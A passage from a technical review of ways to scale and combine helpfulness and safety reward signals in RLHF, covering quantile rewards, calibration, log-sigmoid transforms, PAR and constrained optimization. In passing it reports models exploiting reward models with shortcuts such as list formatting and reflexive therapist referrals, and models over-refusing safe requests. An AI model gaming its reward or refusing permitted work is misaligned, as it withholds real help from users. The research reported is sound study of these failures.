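| A loss | 0.07 | 0 | 0.02 | 6% |

A detail that looks like a programmer's convenience thus changes safety's weight by a factor of more than seven.

The rule for ties also matters when a judge gives most responses the same grade. Suppose a judge gives 10% of the starting model's responses a 6, 75% an 8 and 15% a 9. If ties count as wins, the gap between a 6 and an 8 becomes 0.75 and the gap between an 8 and a 9 becomes 0.15, so training mainly discourages poor responses. If ties count as losses, the gaps are 0.10 and 0.75, so training mainly rewards exceptional responses. Counting each tie as half a win gives nearly equal gaps of 0.43 and 0.45.

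### Training on quantiles

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) uses quantiles to avoid estimating $Z(x)$, the normalizing number in the formula for the ideal model under a KL penalty. If developers knew $Z(x)$, they could train on existing responses by fitting each one's probability to its ideal value. But $Z(x)$ is hard to estimate because it is an average over everything the starting model might write, and rare high scores dominate that average. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples.

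Quantiles avoid the estimate because their distribution is known in advance:

$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du = \beta\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big)$$

Training then minimizes the squared error

$$\left( Q(x,y) - \beta \log Z - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right)^2$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, $\beta \log Z$ is 0.77, so the first updates raise the probability of a response only if it ranks in the top 23% for its prompt. The formula for $Z$ applies to scores without ties, so sources with only a few possible values need a separate calculation.

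The researchers compared QRPO with three methods that learn from pairs of responses. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and its variant SimPO use only a label for which response is better, while REBEL uses the difference between the two scores. All four methods got their training signal from the same reward model, ArmoRM. Each method had the same tuning budget, and the researchers trained 225 models in all. The table shows the length-corrected percentage of comparisons each method won on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark. Magpie and UltraFeedback are the training datasets.

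| Training | Llama 8B, Magpie | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 27.2 |
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 |

QRPO came first or tied for first in every column. On programming problems, it passed 32.7% of test cases, compared with 30.2% for DPO and 26.1% for REBEL. The comparison with REBEL is the closest to a test of quantiles against raw scores, though REBEL also differs by training on pairs. These runs show that quantiles work as a training signal, but not whether they fix a scale mismatch, because none of the runs mixed reward sources.

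The chat models in the table needed only one reference response per prompt on Magpie and three on UltraFeedback. With a single reference, the estimated quantile is either 0 or 1, so it works as a pass/fail test. Extra references helped steadily when the training responses came from the starting model. They added little when a stronger model had written the responses, since most of those already scored near or above the top of the starting model's range. The quantiles also crowd together near 1 once the model being trained regularly beats its starting point, and Matrenok and colleagues suggest replacing the reference model with the latest version.

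Balashankar and colleagues used quantiles as rewards in PPO. They trained a PaLM 2 model for helpfulness, harmlessness and summarization, with a reward model for each, and had a larger model judge the results. For helpfulness and harmlessness, quantile rewards gave higher win rates against the starting model than raw scores did at equal KL divergence. The results were similar to GRPO's, but the method did not require sampling a group of responses at every step.

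They then reshaped the quantiles to suit particular uses. For harmlessness, they imagined an attacker who samples several responses and keeps the worst, and trained on

$$\Phi(u) = -e^{-10u}$$

Moving from the bottom of the range to the 10th percentile adds 0.63 on this scale, while moving from the 50th to the 60th adds 0.004. Using this scale raised the win rate by up to 5% over the best earlier method when the judge compared the worst of four responses from each model. Such a curve gives bad responses more weight but can't recover how bad they were, so two responses that both score below everything the starting model wrote get the same value, even if only one is dangerous.

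### Win rates in place of grades

Motwani and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write fiction, using a frozen copy of the model as the judge. They could use Dr. GRPO without bringing back the scale mismatch, because untied win rates in a group of a given size always have the same spread if the judge's comparisons are consistent.

On their fiction benchmark, the model trained on win rates won 73.9% of comparisons with the original, while a model trained on absolute grades won 57.5%. On a second writing benchmark, the two scored about the same, at 80.9 and 80.3. The win-rate method also introduced its grading criteria gradually, one every 100 steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing grades with win rates.

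The average win rate within a group is always one half, so a developer can't track progress by watching the reward. Absolute grades, however, can overstate progress. In one run with a fixed set of criteria, they rose almost to the maximum while the model's win rate against the original model showed no consistent improvement.

### Labels from routed reward models

A developer can go further and keep only one bit from each comparison. DPO trains directly on pairs in which $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the other, with the loss

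$$-\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \right)$$

A reward model's scores only determine which response is $y^+$, so leads of eight points and 0.1 points produce the same loss. At the start of training both terms are zero, so every pair has the same multiplier on its log-probability gradients, whichever reward model labelled it. The multiplier later shrinks for pairs that the trained model already orders correctly, but it never depends on the reward model's scale.

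In *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, Wu and Lu (2025) take advantage of this by letting a router choose which of four small reward models labels each pair. The router, BayesianRouter, first learns from about 50,000 human-labelled pairs which reward model tends to be right on which kind of pair. During training, it keeps adjusting its choices according to how well the language model fits the resulting labels. The table compares it with other ways of labelling the pairs. The first two benchmarks give win rates against the untrained model, and the last two give accuracy.

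| Source of labels | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50.0 | 50.0 | 67.6 | 54.3 |
| Best single reward model for each benchmark | 61.9 | 64.8 | 74.5 | 57.0 |
| Random choice for each pair | 58.4 | 61.2 | 73.5 | 56.1 |
| Majority vote of all four | 60.8 | 63.4 | 74.2 | 56.7 |
| BayesianRouter | 63.2 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 57.4 |

The router beat the best single model by only 0.4 to 1.4 points, and Wu and Lu do not report how much results vary between runs. Random routing did worse than the best single model throughout, so mixing sources does not help by itself. In a separate test on pairs with known answers, the router labeled 88.2% correctly, compared with 87.7% for the best single model and 84.5% for a random choice of model.

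Scale still matters for the router's own reward, which is the average loss of the batch minus the loss on the pair. Its typical size drifts during training, so Wu and Lu rescale it to put the 20th percentile of past values at 0 and the 80th at 1, and cut off anything outside that range. The reward seems to be a weak signal, since a router that learned from it alone chose correct labels 85.7% of the time, barely better than chance selection.

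Preference labels have drawbacks too. The reward model ArmoRM was trained not to favour long responses, but Matrenok and colleagues found that models trained on its labels with DPO and SimPO were still biased towards length. Models trained with QRPO and REBEL, which use the scores, were not.

Ties also affect the balance between categories. If a safety judge passes 93% of responses, two responses to the same prompt get different verdicts only 13% of the time. If a developer starts with equal numbers of safety and helpfulness pairs and drops the ties, safety makes up about 12% of the remaining pairs, almost the same share as it had with raw scores. Setting quotas for untied pairs rather than for prompts would correct this.

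Wu and Lu tested their router only with DPO, though they suggest it could also help PPO. In PPO, the chosen reward model's score would go into the advantage, so the developer would again have to put the four models' scores on a common scale.

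## Calibrating score margins against a reference response

Standard deviations and ranks are computed from the scores alone. A developer can also compare a source's scores with human preferences by checking how often people prefer the higher-scoring response when two responses differ by a given margin. The simplest way to use this check is to fit a temperature, a single number that divides all of a source's scores.

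### One temperature for each source

To fit a temperature, the developer needs pairs of responses that people have compared and that the source never saw in training. The source scores both responses in each pair. Let $m_i$ be the preferred response's score minus the other's, which is negative when the source ranks the pair wrongly. The temperature $T_k$ is the number that minimizes

$$-\sum_i \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{m_i}{T_k}\right)$$

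This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, but with one adjustable number instead of a whole network. If all the margins have the same size $M$ and the source ranks a share $a$ of the pairs correctly, the solution is

$$T_k = \frac{M}{\log\big(a/(1-a)\big)}$$

The table applies this formula to a helpfulness model with typical margins of 4 and a safety model with typical margins of 0.5.

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Safety, if more accurate |
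|---|---|---|---|
| Typical margin | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Temperature | 2.89 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Margin after division | 1.39 | 1.39 | 2.20 |

When the two models are equally accurate, the 8-to-1 difference disappears. When the safety model is more accurate, its margins are 1.6 times as large as the helpfulness model's, so it would have about 61% of the weight in an even mixture of prompts. Whitening would give both models the same spread even if one were guessing. Calibration gives a source that guesses an infinite temperature, which removes it from training.

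The method works badly at the other extreme, when people agree with nearly all of a source's verdicts. A verifier's margins are all 0 or 1, and if people agree with 99% of its verdicts, its temperature is 0.22. As agreement approaches 100%, the temperature approaches zero and the verifier's weight grows without limit.

After the division, a margin of 1 means that 73% of annotators prefer the higher-scoring response, whichever source produced the scores. A developer who cares more about one source's judgments still has to add a weight. The fit also balances a source's errors only over the whole set of pairs, so a helpfulness model could still be overconfident about stories and underconfident about factual questions. Correcting that would take a separate temperature for each category.

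Categories with few labelled pairs would have unreliable temperatures. Raj faced the same difficulty with human raters, some of whom had supplied only six ratings. Predictions of their scores on the 0–100 scale had a typical error of 27.1 points without calibration and 25.5 with one multiplier and offset shared by all raters. Fitting each rater separately reduced the error to 23.7. Pulling each rater's multiplier and offset towards the average, more strongly for raters with less data, reduced it to 23.3. In a PPO test, training on the uncalibrated reward collapsed once the KL divergence reached 1.0, while training on the calibrated reward did not. That calibration varied by rater, so the test doesn't show what one temperature per source would do.

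### Preference strength in the reward-model loss

Another approach is to build the strength of a preference into the reward model's training. Llama 2's reward models did this with the extra term that demanded a wider gap when annotators called a response "significantly better". Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared such a term with a new alternative. Annotators marked one response as slightly better, better or much better than the other, which gives each pair a strength $a$ of 1, 2 or 3. With $m$ as the preferred response's lead, the three losses are

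$$\underbrace{-\log \sigma(m)}_{\text{regular}} \qquad \underbrace{-\log \sigma(m - a)}_{\text{margin}} \qquad \underbrace{-a \log \sigma(m)}_{\text{scaled}}$$

The margin loss widens the gaps between scores, so they no longer match the log-odds of preference. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer the first of two responses and all report the same strength of preference. The regular loss is lowest at a score gap of 2.20, the log-odds of 90%. The margin loss is lowest at a gap of 3.10 when the strength is 1 and 5.08 when it is 3. A single temperature can't undo this afterwards, because the amount of widening differs from pair to pair.

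The scaled loss treats pairs with stronger preferences as if they appeared more often in the data, so in this example the score margin that minimizes it stays at 2.20. The margin changes only when annotators on one side have stronger preferences than those on the other. If annotators split evenly, but those who choose the first response call it much better and those who choose the second call it slightly better, the best margin is $\log 3$, or 1.10. The scores learned with the scaled loss therefore reflect some information about importance.

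NVIDIA's researchers trained two sets of 70-billion-parameter reward models on about 6,800 pairs, one starting from a chat model and the other from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model ranks two responses correctly.

| Loss | From the chat model | From the rating model |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 91.5% | 92.7% |
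| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The scaled loss did best both times, by about a point. The benchmark counts only correct rankings, so it can't show whether the new scores are easier to combine with scores from another source.

Strength labels are also noisy. Agreement among the annotators' raw choices was 0.49, where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.88 only after the researchers kept the three most similar labels for each pair and discarded pairs with wide disagreement or no overall preference.

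The rating model alone reached 93.0%. It predicts helpfulness on a 0-to-4 scale defined by the annotation guidelines, so its scores have a zero and a unit, which Bradley-Terry scores lack. But the ratings are coarser than direct comparisons. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

### From a margin to the probability of a good response

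Temperatures and strength labels leave the reward a straight-line function of the score, so each further point is worth as much as the last. In 2024, Wang and colleagues proposed a curve instead, which they derived from a different goal for training. They wanted the model to write what the starting model would write if it gave only good responses. Let $G$ be the event that a response is good. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a response given that it is good is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,P(G \mid x,y)$. An exponent controls how strongly training pushes towards good responses:

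$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; P(G \mid x,y)^{1/\beta}$$

The ideal model under a KL penalty multiplies each starting probability by $\exp(u/\beta)$, where $u$ is the reward. The two expressions match if

$$u(x,y) = \log P(G \mid x,y)$$

The remaining step is to define "good". Wang and colleagues call a response good if an annotator would prefer it to a chosen reference response for the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the probability directly, and the reward becomes

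$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)$$

where $r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ is the reference response's score. They call this the log-sigmoid-centered (LSC) transformation. The arbitrary offset of a prompt appears in both scores and cancels. That has to happen before the curve is applied, because a curve treats 4 and 54 differently even if the 50 points between them mean nothing.

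The transformation fixes the problem with very high scores. For a response that beats the reference 99.9% of the time and another that beats it 99% of the time, raw scores made the ideal model favour the first by a factor of ten at $\beta = 1$. With transformed scores the factor is

$$\frac{0.999}{0.99} = 1.01$$

An extra point counts for less as a response's score rises relative to the reference's. If $z$ is the response's score minus the reference's, the slope of the curve is $1 - \sigma(z)$, which is 0.98 four points below the reference, 0.5 at the reference and 0.02 four points above it. The transformed score can rise at most $\log 2$, or 0.69, above its value at the reference, so a response that matches a safe refusal on safety has little left to gain by becoming more cautious. Below the reference, the transformed score can fall without limit, so a catastrophic response still scores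 much lower than a poor one, a difference that ranks and quantiles discard.

### Adding the properties

For several properties, Wang and colleagues want responses that are good on all of them at once. Each reward model estimates only the probability that a response is good on its own property, and those separate probabilities don't determine the joint one. The researchers therefore assume independence: for a given prompt and response, whether an annotator finds it good on one property says nothing about the judgments on the others. The probabilities then multiply, and their logarithms add:

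$$u(x,y) = \sum_k \log \sigma\big(r_k(x,y) - r_{k,\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Suppose one response beats both the helpfulness and harmlessness references 90% of the time. Another beats the helpfulness reference 45% of the time and the harmlessness reference 99% of the time.

| | Both at 90% | 45% and 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw margins | 2.20 + 2.20 = 4.39 | −0.20 + 4.60 = 4.39 |
| Probability of being good on both | 0.81 | 0.45 |

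The raw rewards of the two responses have the same sum, so training on that sum favours neither. With the transformed rewards at $\beta = 1$, training favours the balanced response by 0.81 to 0.4455, or about 1.8 to 1.

The independence assumption applies to the judgments of one response, so helpfulness and harmlessness can still trade off across responses. The assumption can fail when a prompt is ambiguous. Annotators who think a burglar is asking about locks may judge a detailed answer both harmful and unhelpful, while those who think a locksmith is asking have neither objection. The assumption fails completely if two reward models measure the same thing. If both give a response an 80% chance of being good, the joint probability is 0.80, but the formula gives 0.64 because it counts the same property twice. The same overlap distorts a sum of normalized rewards.

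### The helpfulness and harmlessness experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the transformation on Anthropic's public preference data, which has about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They used half of each set to train a reward model with 220 million parameters and kept the other half for reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the smallest PaLM 2 model on the preferred helpful responses, then trained it with PPO for 20,000 steps at several values of the KL coefficient.

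For harmlessness, the researchers used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. No canned reply is helpful, so for helpfulness they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and used the 85th percentile of their scores. To estimate this percentile for any prompt, they trained two small predictors, one for the mean score and one for the standard deviation, and assumed the scores were normally distributed.

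The evaluation used a larger reward model, trained on the same preference data but not used to train the language model, and a prompted PaLM 2 model that compared responses in both orders. In the runs with a single property, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw one according to both evaluators, at every KL divergence from the starting model. Transformed rewards cover a narrower range and needed a smaller KL coefficient to produce the same drift, so comparing at equal KL divergence removes any advantage that a different coefficient could supply.

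Training on the transformed reward also left fewer responses with very low or very high scores. The drop in very high scores matters because models trained on raw scores had learned shortcuts. For helpfulness, they tended to format answers as lists. For harmlessness, they often told people to see a therapist, doctor or lawyer. Both habits were much less common with transformed rewards.

To train for both properties, Wang and colleagues used prompts only from the helpfulness data, because earlier work had found that harmlessness training easily crowded out helpfulness. They compared the sum of transformed rewards with

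$$w\,r_{\text{help}} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{harm}}$$

for values of $w$ from 0.1 to 0.9, and reported the best. That was 0.6 for PPO and 0.5 for a simpler procedure, best-of-$k$, which draws up to 191 responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest combined reward. A response won if it beat the starting model's median on helpfulness and also on harmlessness, according to the larger reward model.

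The transformed sum had the higher joint win rate in both procedures. Wang and colleagues published these rates as curves against KL divergence, without a table of values. Best-of-$k$ and lightly trained models have little opportunity to exploit a reward model, so the transformed sum's advantage there comes mainly from requiring both properties. With heavier training, which gives more opportunity for exploitation, the raw sum's win rate declined and the gap became much larger. The transformed sum also produced responses whose two scores were closer together, whereas the raw sum often produced a very high score on one property and a much lower one on the other.

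The sweep over $w$ limits what this experiment shows about scale mismatch. A constant difference in scale is equivalent to a different $w$, so the best raw baseline already corrected any such mismatch within the range of the sweep. The transformed sum's improvement over that baseline must therefore come from the shape of the curve.

The researchers also tested the two parts of the transformation separately on helpfulness. Subtracting the reference score alone changed nothing, as expected, since in theory an offset has no effect on the ideal model. Applying the log-sigmoid alone gave worse results than using raw scores. This amounts to using a reference score of zero for every prompt, which is too high for some prompts and too low for others.

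Another test of subtraction alone had a different result. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama with PPO after subtracting the starting model's average score over several responses to the same prompt from each reward. GPT-4 preferred this model in 20.6% of helpfulness comparisons and one trained with ordinary PPO in 10.8%, with the rest tied. For harmlessness the figures were 21.7% and 10.7%. The subtraction doesn't change the ideal model, so the gain must come from how training approaches it. One possible reason is a steadier baseline. Another is that their PPO divided rewards by a running standard deviation. If the program computed it after the subtraction, removing the differences between prompts would have reduced the divisor and enlarged the useful differences within each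 prompt.

### Scale survives below the reference

The transformation treats a margin as log-odds. Margins from well-calibrated reward models already share this unit, but the transformation does not put margins from poorly calibrated models on a common scale. When a response scores far below the reference, $\log \sigma(z)$ is almost equal to the margin $z$, so multiplying a source's scores by eight makes its penalties for such responses about eight times as large.

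The two sources from earlier have within-prompt spreads of 2.0 and 0.25. For each source, the table shows how much a response's transformed reward rises as the response improves one spread at a time.

| Position relative to the reference | Helpfulness gain | Safety gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From two spreads below to one below | 1.89 | 0.15 | 12.8 |
| From one spread below to the reference | 1.43 | 0.13 | 10.8 |
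| From the reference to one spread above | 0.57 | 0.12 | 4.8 |
| From one spread above to two above | 0.11 | 0.10 | 1.1 |

For good responses the mismatch nearly disappears. For poor ones it is worse than the original 8 to 1, because the narrow safety scores never get far enough from the reference to reach the steep part of the curve. Poor responses are the ones that matter most for safety. Dividing by a temperature before applying the curve would correct this:

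$$u_k(x,y) = \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_k(x,y) - r_{k,\mathrm{ref}}(x)}{T_k}\right)$$

The choice of reference also acts as a weight. Wang and colleagues note that a lower reference for one property makes its reward level off sooner, which shifts training towards the other property. The best raw weight on helpfulness for PPO was 0.6, so they raised the helpfulness reference from the starting model's median to its 75th percentile.

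The reference is hard to use as a weight because its effect depends on how widely a source's scores are spread and on the response being scored. If helpfulness scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.0, moving the reference from the 15th to the 85th percentile raises the slope at the median response from 0.11 to 0.89, a factor of eight. For safety scores with a standard deviation of 0.25, the same move raises it from 0.44 to 0.56, a factor of 1.3. For responses that score far below both references on helpfulness, the slope is close to 1 with either reference.

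An ordinary multiplier would be easier to adjust. Wang and colleagues avoided using one because they saw no clear interpretation for it, but an interpretation follows from their derivation. Multiplying the safety term by 3 cubes the probability that a response is good on safety, which gives the probability that three independent annotators would all prefer the response to the safety reference.

### Making the slope a setting

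Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, set the slope below the reference directly. They borrowed their curve from economics, where each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before and a severe shortage is very costly. With the settings they chose, it is

$$u = \begin{cases} \log(r - \tau + 1) & \text{if } r > \tau \\ b\,(r - \tau) & \text{if } r \le \tau \end{cases}$$

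where $\tau$ is a threshold and $b$ is the slope below it. They applied this to the harmlessness score, added the raw helpfulness score, and compared the result with a plain sum. The language model and both reward models were versions of Gemma with 2 billion parameters, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model judged the responses. Win rates in the table are against the plain sum and exclude ties.

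| Slope below threshold | Above threshold | Harmlessness wins | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Logarithm | 75% | 55% | 52% |
| 2 | Straight line, slope 1 | 65% | 52% | 60% |
| 1 | Logarithm | 88% | 82% | 7% |

Doubling the penalty for harmful responses, with no other change, beat the plain sum on both properties. The last row is much harder to explain. With a slope of 1, the transformation leaves low harmlessness scores unchanged and compresses high ones, which should give helpfulness more influence. Instead, the model became evasive and lost 93% of the untied helpfulness comparisons. A single bad run could explain this, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe their method as somewhat sensitive to its settings.

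They also used a threshold of zero for every prompt, and they consider a fixed threshold more principled than one that depends on the prompt. That is hard to defend for Bradley-Terry scores, because their zero can differ from prompt to prompt. Wang and colleagues believe this variation is why the log-sigmoid did worse than raw scores when they tested it without a reference. The fixed threshold may have worked here because the offsets in these reward models were small.

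### Removing the logarithm

Without the logarithm, the transformed reward is the probability itself. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, call this Preference as Reward (PAR). They average it over $M$ reference responses from the starting model:

$$u(x,y) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x, y_{\mathrm{ref},j})\big)$$

The system in *The Perfect Blend* also calibrates its reward scores against a reference response. PAR lies between 0 and 1, so no source can impose an unlimited penalty. With spreads of 2.0 for helpfulness and 0.25 for safety, moving one spread above or below the reference changes the helpfulness reward 6.1 times as much as the safety reward. Moving a second spread in the same direction changes it 1.7 times as much. But the curve flattens at the bottom as well as the top. A response four points below the reference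 gets a reward of 0.018 and one ten points below gets almost 0, so training hardly distinguishes bad responses from catastrophic ones.

Fu and colleagues compared PAR with other ways of transforming a reward model's scores. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO for one pass over about 33,000 prompts, using one helpfulness-style reward model and ten reference responses per prompt. The table gives length-corrected win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.

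| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Whitened with running statistics | 0.03% |
| Log-sigmoid-centered | 47.6% |
| Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

The log-sigmoid transformation prevented the collapse seen with raw scores, but its final win rate was still below the 50% that would mean no change. This weakens the claim that it protects against reward hacking. But Wang and colleagues tried many KL coefficients and compared models with the same drift, while Fu and colleagues used a single coefficient of 0.005. The two best methods both keep rewards between 0 and 1, where the same coefficient restrains the model more strongly relative to the reward. In a separate test on raw scores, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate, so part of PAR's lead may come from a difference in restraint that a better coefficient would reduce.

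The experiments support using a reference more clearly. Fu and colleagues tried several S-shaped curves with and without a reference, and the versions with one always won more often. A single reference response was enough for good performance. None of the experiments combined PAR with a second reward source, so its effect on a mismatch between sources can only be inferred from arithmetic.

On Anthropic's helpfulness data, PAR prevented PPO from collapsing with two larger models, Gemma 9B and Llama 8B, but made little difference with Qwen3 4B, which was stable without it. PAR raised the win rate of the best checkpoint only slightly. Its main benefit was keeping performance high for longer, which makes it less critical exactly when training stops.

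PAR also helped less with GRPO than with PPO. Fu and colleagues attribute this to PPO's value network, which has trouble learning from very large rewards; GRPO has no value network. GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably also contributes, because it magnifies the small differences that remain after PAR flattens high rewards. For example, four responses that score 4, 5, 6 and 7 points above the reference get log-sigmoid rewards within 0.02 of one another, as intended, but GRPO turns these into advantages of −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.91.

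Leaving out the division preserves the flattening but can stall training. *SHIFT* (2026), which trains video generators, subtracted only the group mean and tried applying a sigmoid to its reward model's scores without a reference. Most scores were so far from zero that the sigmoid made them nearly identical, and the model stopped learning. The researchers returned to raw scores and clipped advantages at a fixed limit. With several sources, a shared limit would most affect the source with the widest spread of advantages, but advantages within the limit would still be in each source's own units.

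## Measured effects on helpfulness and harmlessness

Most of the experiments described so far measured accuracy or win rates, which don't measure whether a change in reward scale makes a model comply with dangerous requests or refuse safe ones. These are the two errors to expect from a badly balanced mixture of helpfulness and safety prompts.

### Three measures of the balance

Harmful compliance is the share of responses that contain disallowed content, usually on prompts that ask for it. Over-refusal is the share of safe requests that the model refuses. Tests for it use requests that only sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" from the public prompt set XSTest. Answer quality covers all other measures, including win rates, accuracy and the tone of refusals.

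A model can score perfectly on one measure and still be useless. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes a first PPO run on human safety data, which produced a model that scored perfectly on safety but refused every safe request in the test. Answer quality also needs its own measure, because a model can answer every safe question without refusing and still answer badly.

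Mu and colleagues combine the first two measures into one number, the harmonic mean

$$F = \frac{2SU}{S+U}$$

where $S$ is the share of responses without unsafe content and $U$ is the share of safe requests that the model doesn't refuse. By human evaluation, a model with no safety training had 6.4% unsafe responses and 1.9% over-refusals, for a score of 95.8. A model trained on human safety data had no unsafe responses and 15.3% over-refusals, for a score of 91.7. The combined score favours the model with no safety training. A developer who considers a percentage point of unsafe responses more than about 2.1 times as bad as a point of over-refusals would prefer the other one.

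The measured rate of unsafe responses also depends on the classifier. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, three automatic classifiers gave the first model rates of 31%, 26% and 14%. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

### What the arithmetic predicts

In the example with spreads of 2.0 and 0.25, helpfulness prompts supply 89% of the update. Safety training still moves the model in the right direction, but slowly, so harmful compliance should stay close to its starting level and over-refusal should stay low. Harmful compliance could instead rise if the habit of answering everything carries over from ordinary prompts to harmful ones.

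An overweighted safety source should reduce harmful compliance quickly. Its effect on over-refusal depends on which prompts it scores. If all of them are dangerous, refusing always earns the higher score, and the model may also start refusing safe requests with similar wording. If they include safe requests that sound dangerous, and the source penalizes refusing them, giving it more weight could reduce over-refusal as well.

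| Overweighted source | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | High | Low | High, until the model exploits the reward |
| Safety, dangerous prompts only | Low | High | Low, with evasive answers |
| Safety, dangerous and safe prompts | Low | Low or moderate | Slow to improve |

In the first two cases, correcting the weights should reduce one kind of error and increase the other. If a new method reduces both kinds, it has probably changed more than the weights, for example by giving the model better information about which requests are safe.

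Training on helpfulness alone is equivalent to setting the safety weight to zero. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that models trained this way were far easier to provoke into harmful responses than models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But Mu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on helpfulness data alone made one of their models safer than it had been after supervised training, and they suggest that the data encouraged politeness. Too little weight on safety may therefore leave a model more harmful than it needs to be without making it more harmful than it was before reinforcement learning.

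### Anthropic's mix of prompts

Bai and colleagues trained a single reward model on two kinds of human comparisons and used it for every prompt. For helpfulness, people asked a model for help and chose the better of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the *more harmful* response, which the reward model learned to score lower.

Many of the early models trained against such a reward model gave the same exaggerated reply to any sensitive question, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed displeasure. To find out why, Bai and colleagues compared one model's scores with those of the responses in the human comparisons. The model's harmlessness scores were near the top of that range, while its helpfulness scores were still typical. They concluded that training had optimized harmlessness too much and helpfulness too little.

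An overweighted safety source would be expected to have this effect, but there was only one reward source. A single reward model can have different within-prompt spreads on different kinds of prompt, but Bai and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. A reply such as "I can't answer that" probably earns a very good harmlessness score, and it is much easier for a model to learn than helpfulness. The comparisons also taught the model what to avoid in a harmful conversation, but not what a thoughtful reply would look like. Equalizing the spreads would not have fixed either problem.

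Bai and colleagues responded by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which raises $p_k$ rather than $s_k$ in the formula for the effective category weight. Raising one is normally not equivalent to raising the other in a run with a KL penalty. But the penalty's coefficient here was only 0.001, and they thought the penalty might be unnecessary, so multiplying the helpfulness scores by a constant would have had nearly the same average effect. They described the larger share as a partial solution and hoped to do better by having people choose the best response to a harmful request.

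They also trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, with mixtures ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. A model trained on only one kind ranked pairs of the other kind correctly much less than half the time. In a separate test, they raised the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a reward model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% for one with 52 billion. A developer can't undo this imbalance by rescaling scores later, because the imbalance changes which response scores higher.

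### Constraints in place of added scores

Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), Meta's system from *The Perfect Blend*, separates the two goals further. Xu and colleagues sort the prompts into five tasks and use three reward models to score them. A helpfulness model scores general chat, instruction following, and mathematics and code. An engagement model scores the engagement task (whether users would like the response), and a smaller safety model scores the harmful intent task.

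Each raw score $r$ first becomes a calibrated reward, $r_{\text{cal}}(x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$, the same formula as Fu and colleagues' Preference as Reward with a single reference response. The reference $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is either a good response from the training data or one that the starting model wrote. Judges then check the response against the constraints for its task, and a violation sets the reward to zero:

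$$r_{\text{con}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_{\text{cal}}(x,y) & \text{if the response meets every constraint} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On harmful prompts, the judge is Llama Guard 2, a published safety classifier. On chat and engagement prompts, another judge checks for false refusals. A helpful but unsafe answer to a harmful prompt therefore gets no reward, and neither does a needless refusal of a harmless question. Adding these verdicts to the reward instead could let a high enough score make up for either failure. However, a permitted response that scores far below the reference gets almost as little reward as a violation.

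CGPO also handles drift from the starting model differently. In its policy-gradient version, it multiplies the reward by

$$\max\left(1 - \frac{\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)}{\mathrm{KL}_{\max}},\; 0\right)$$

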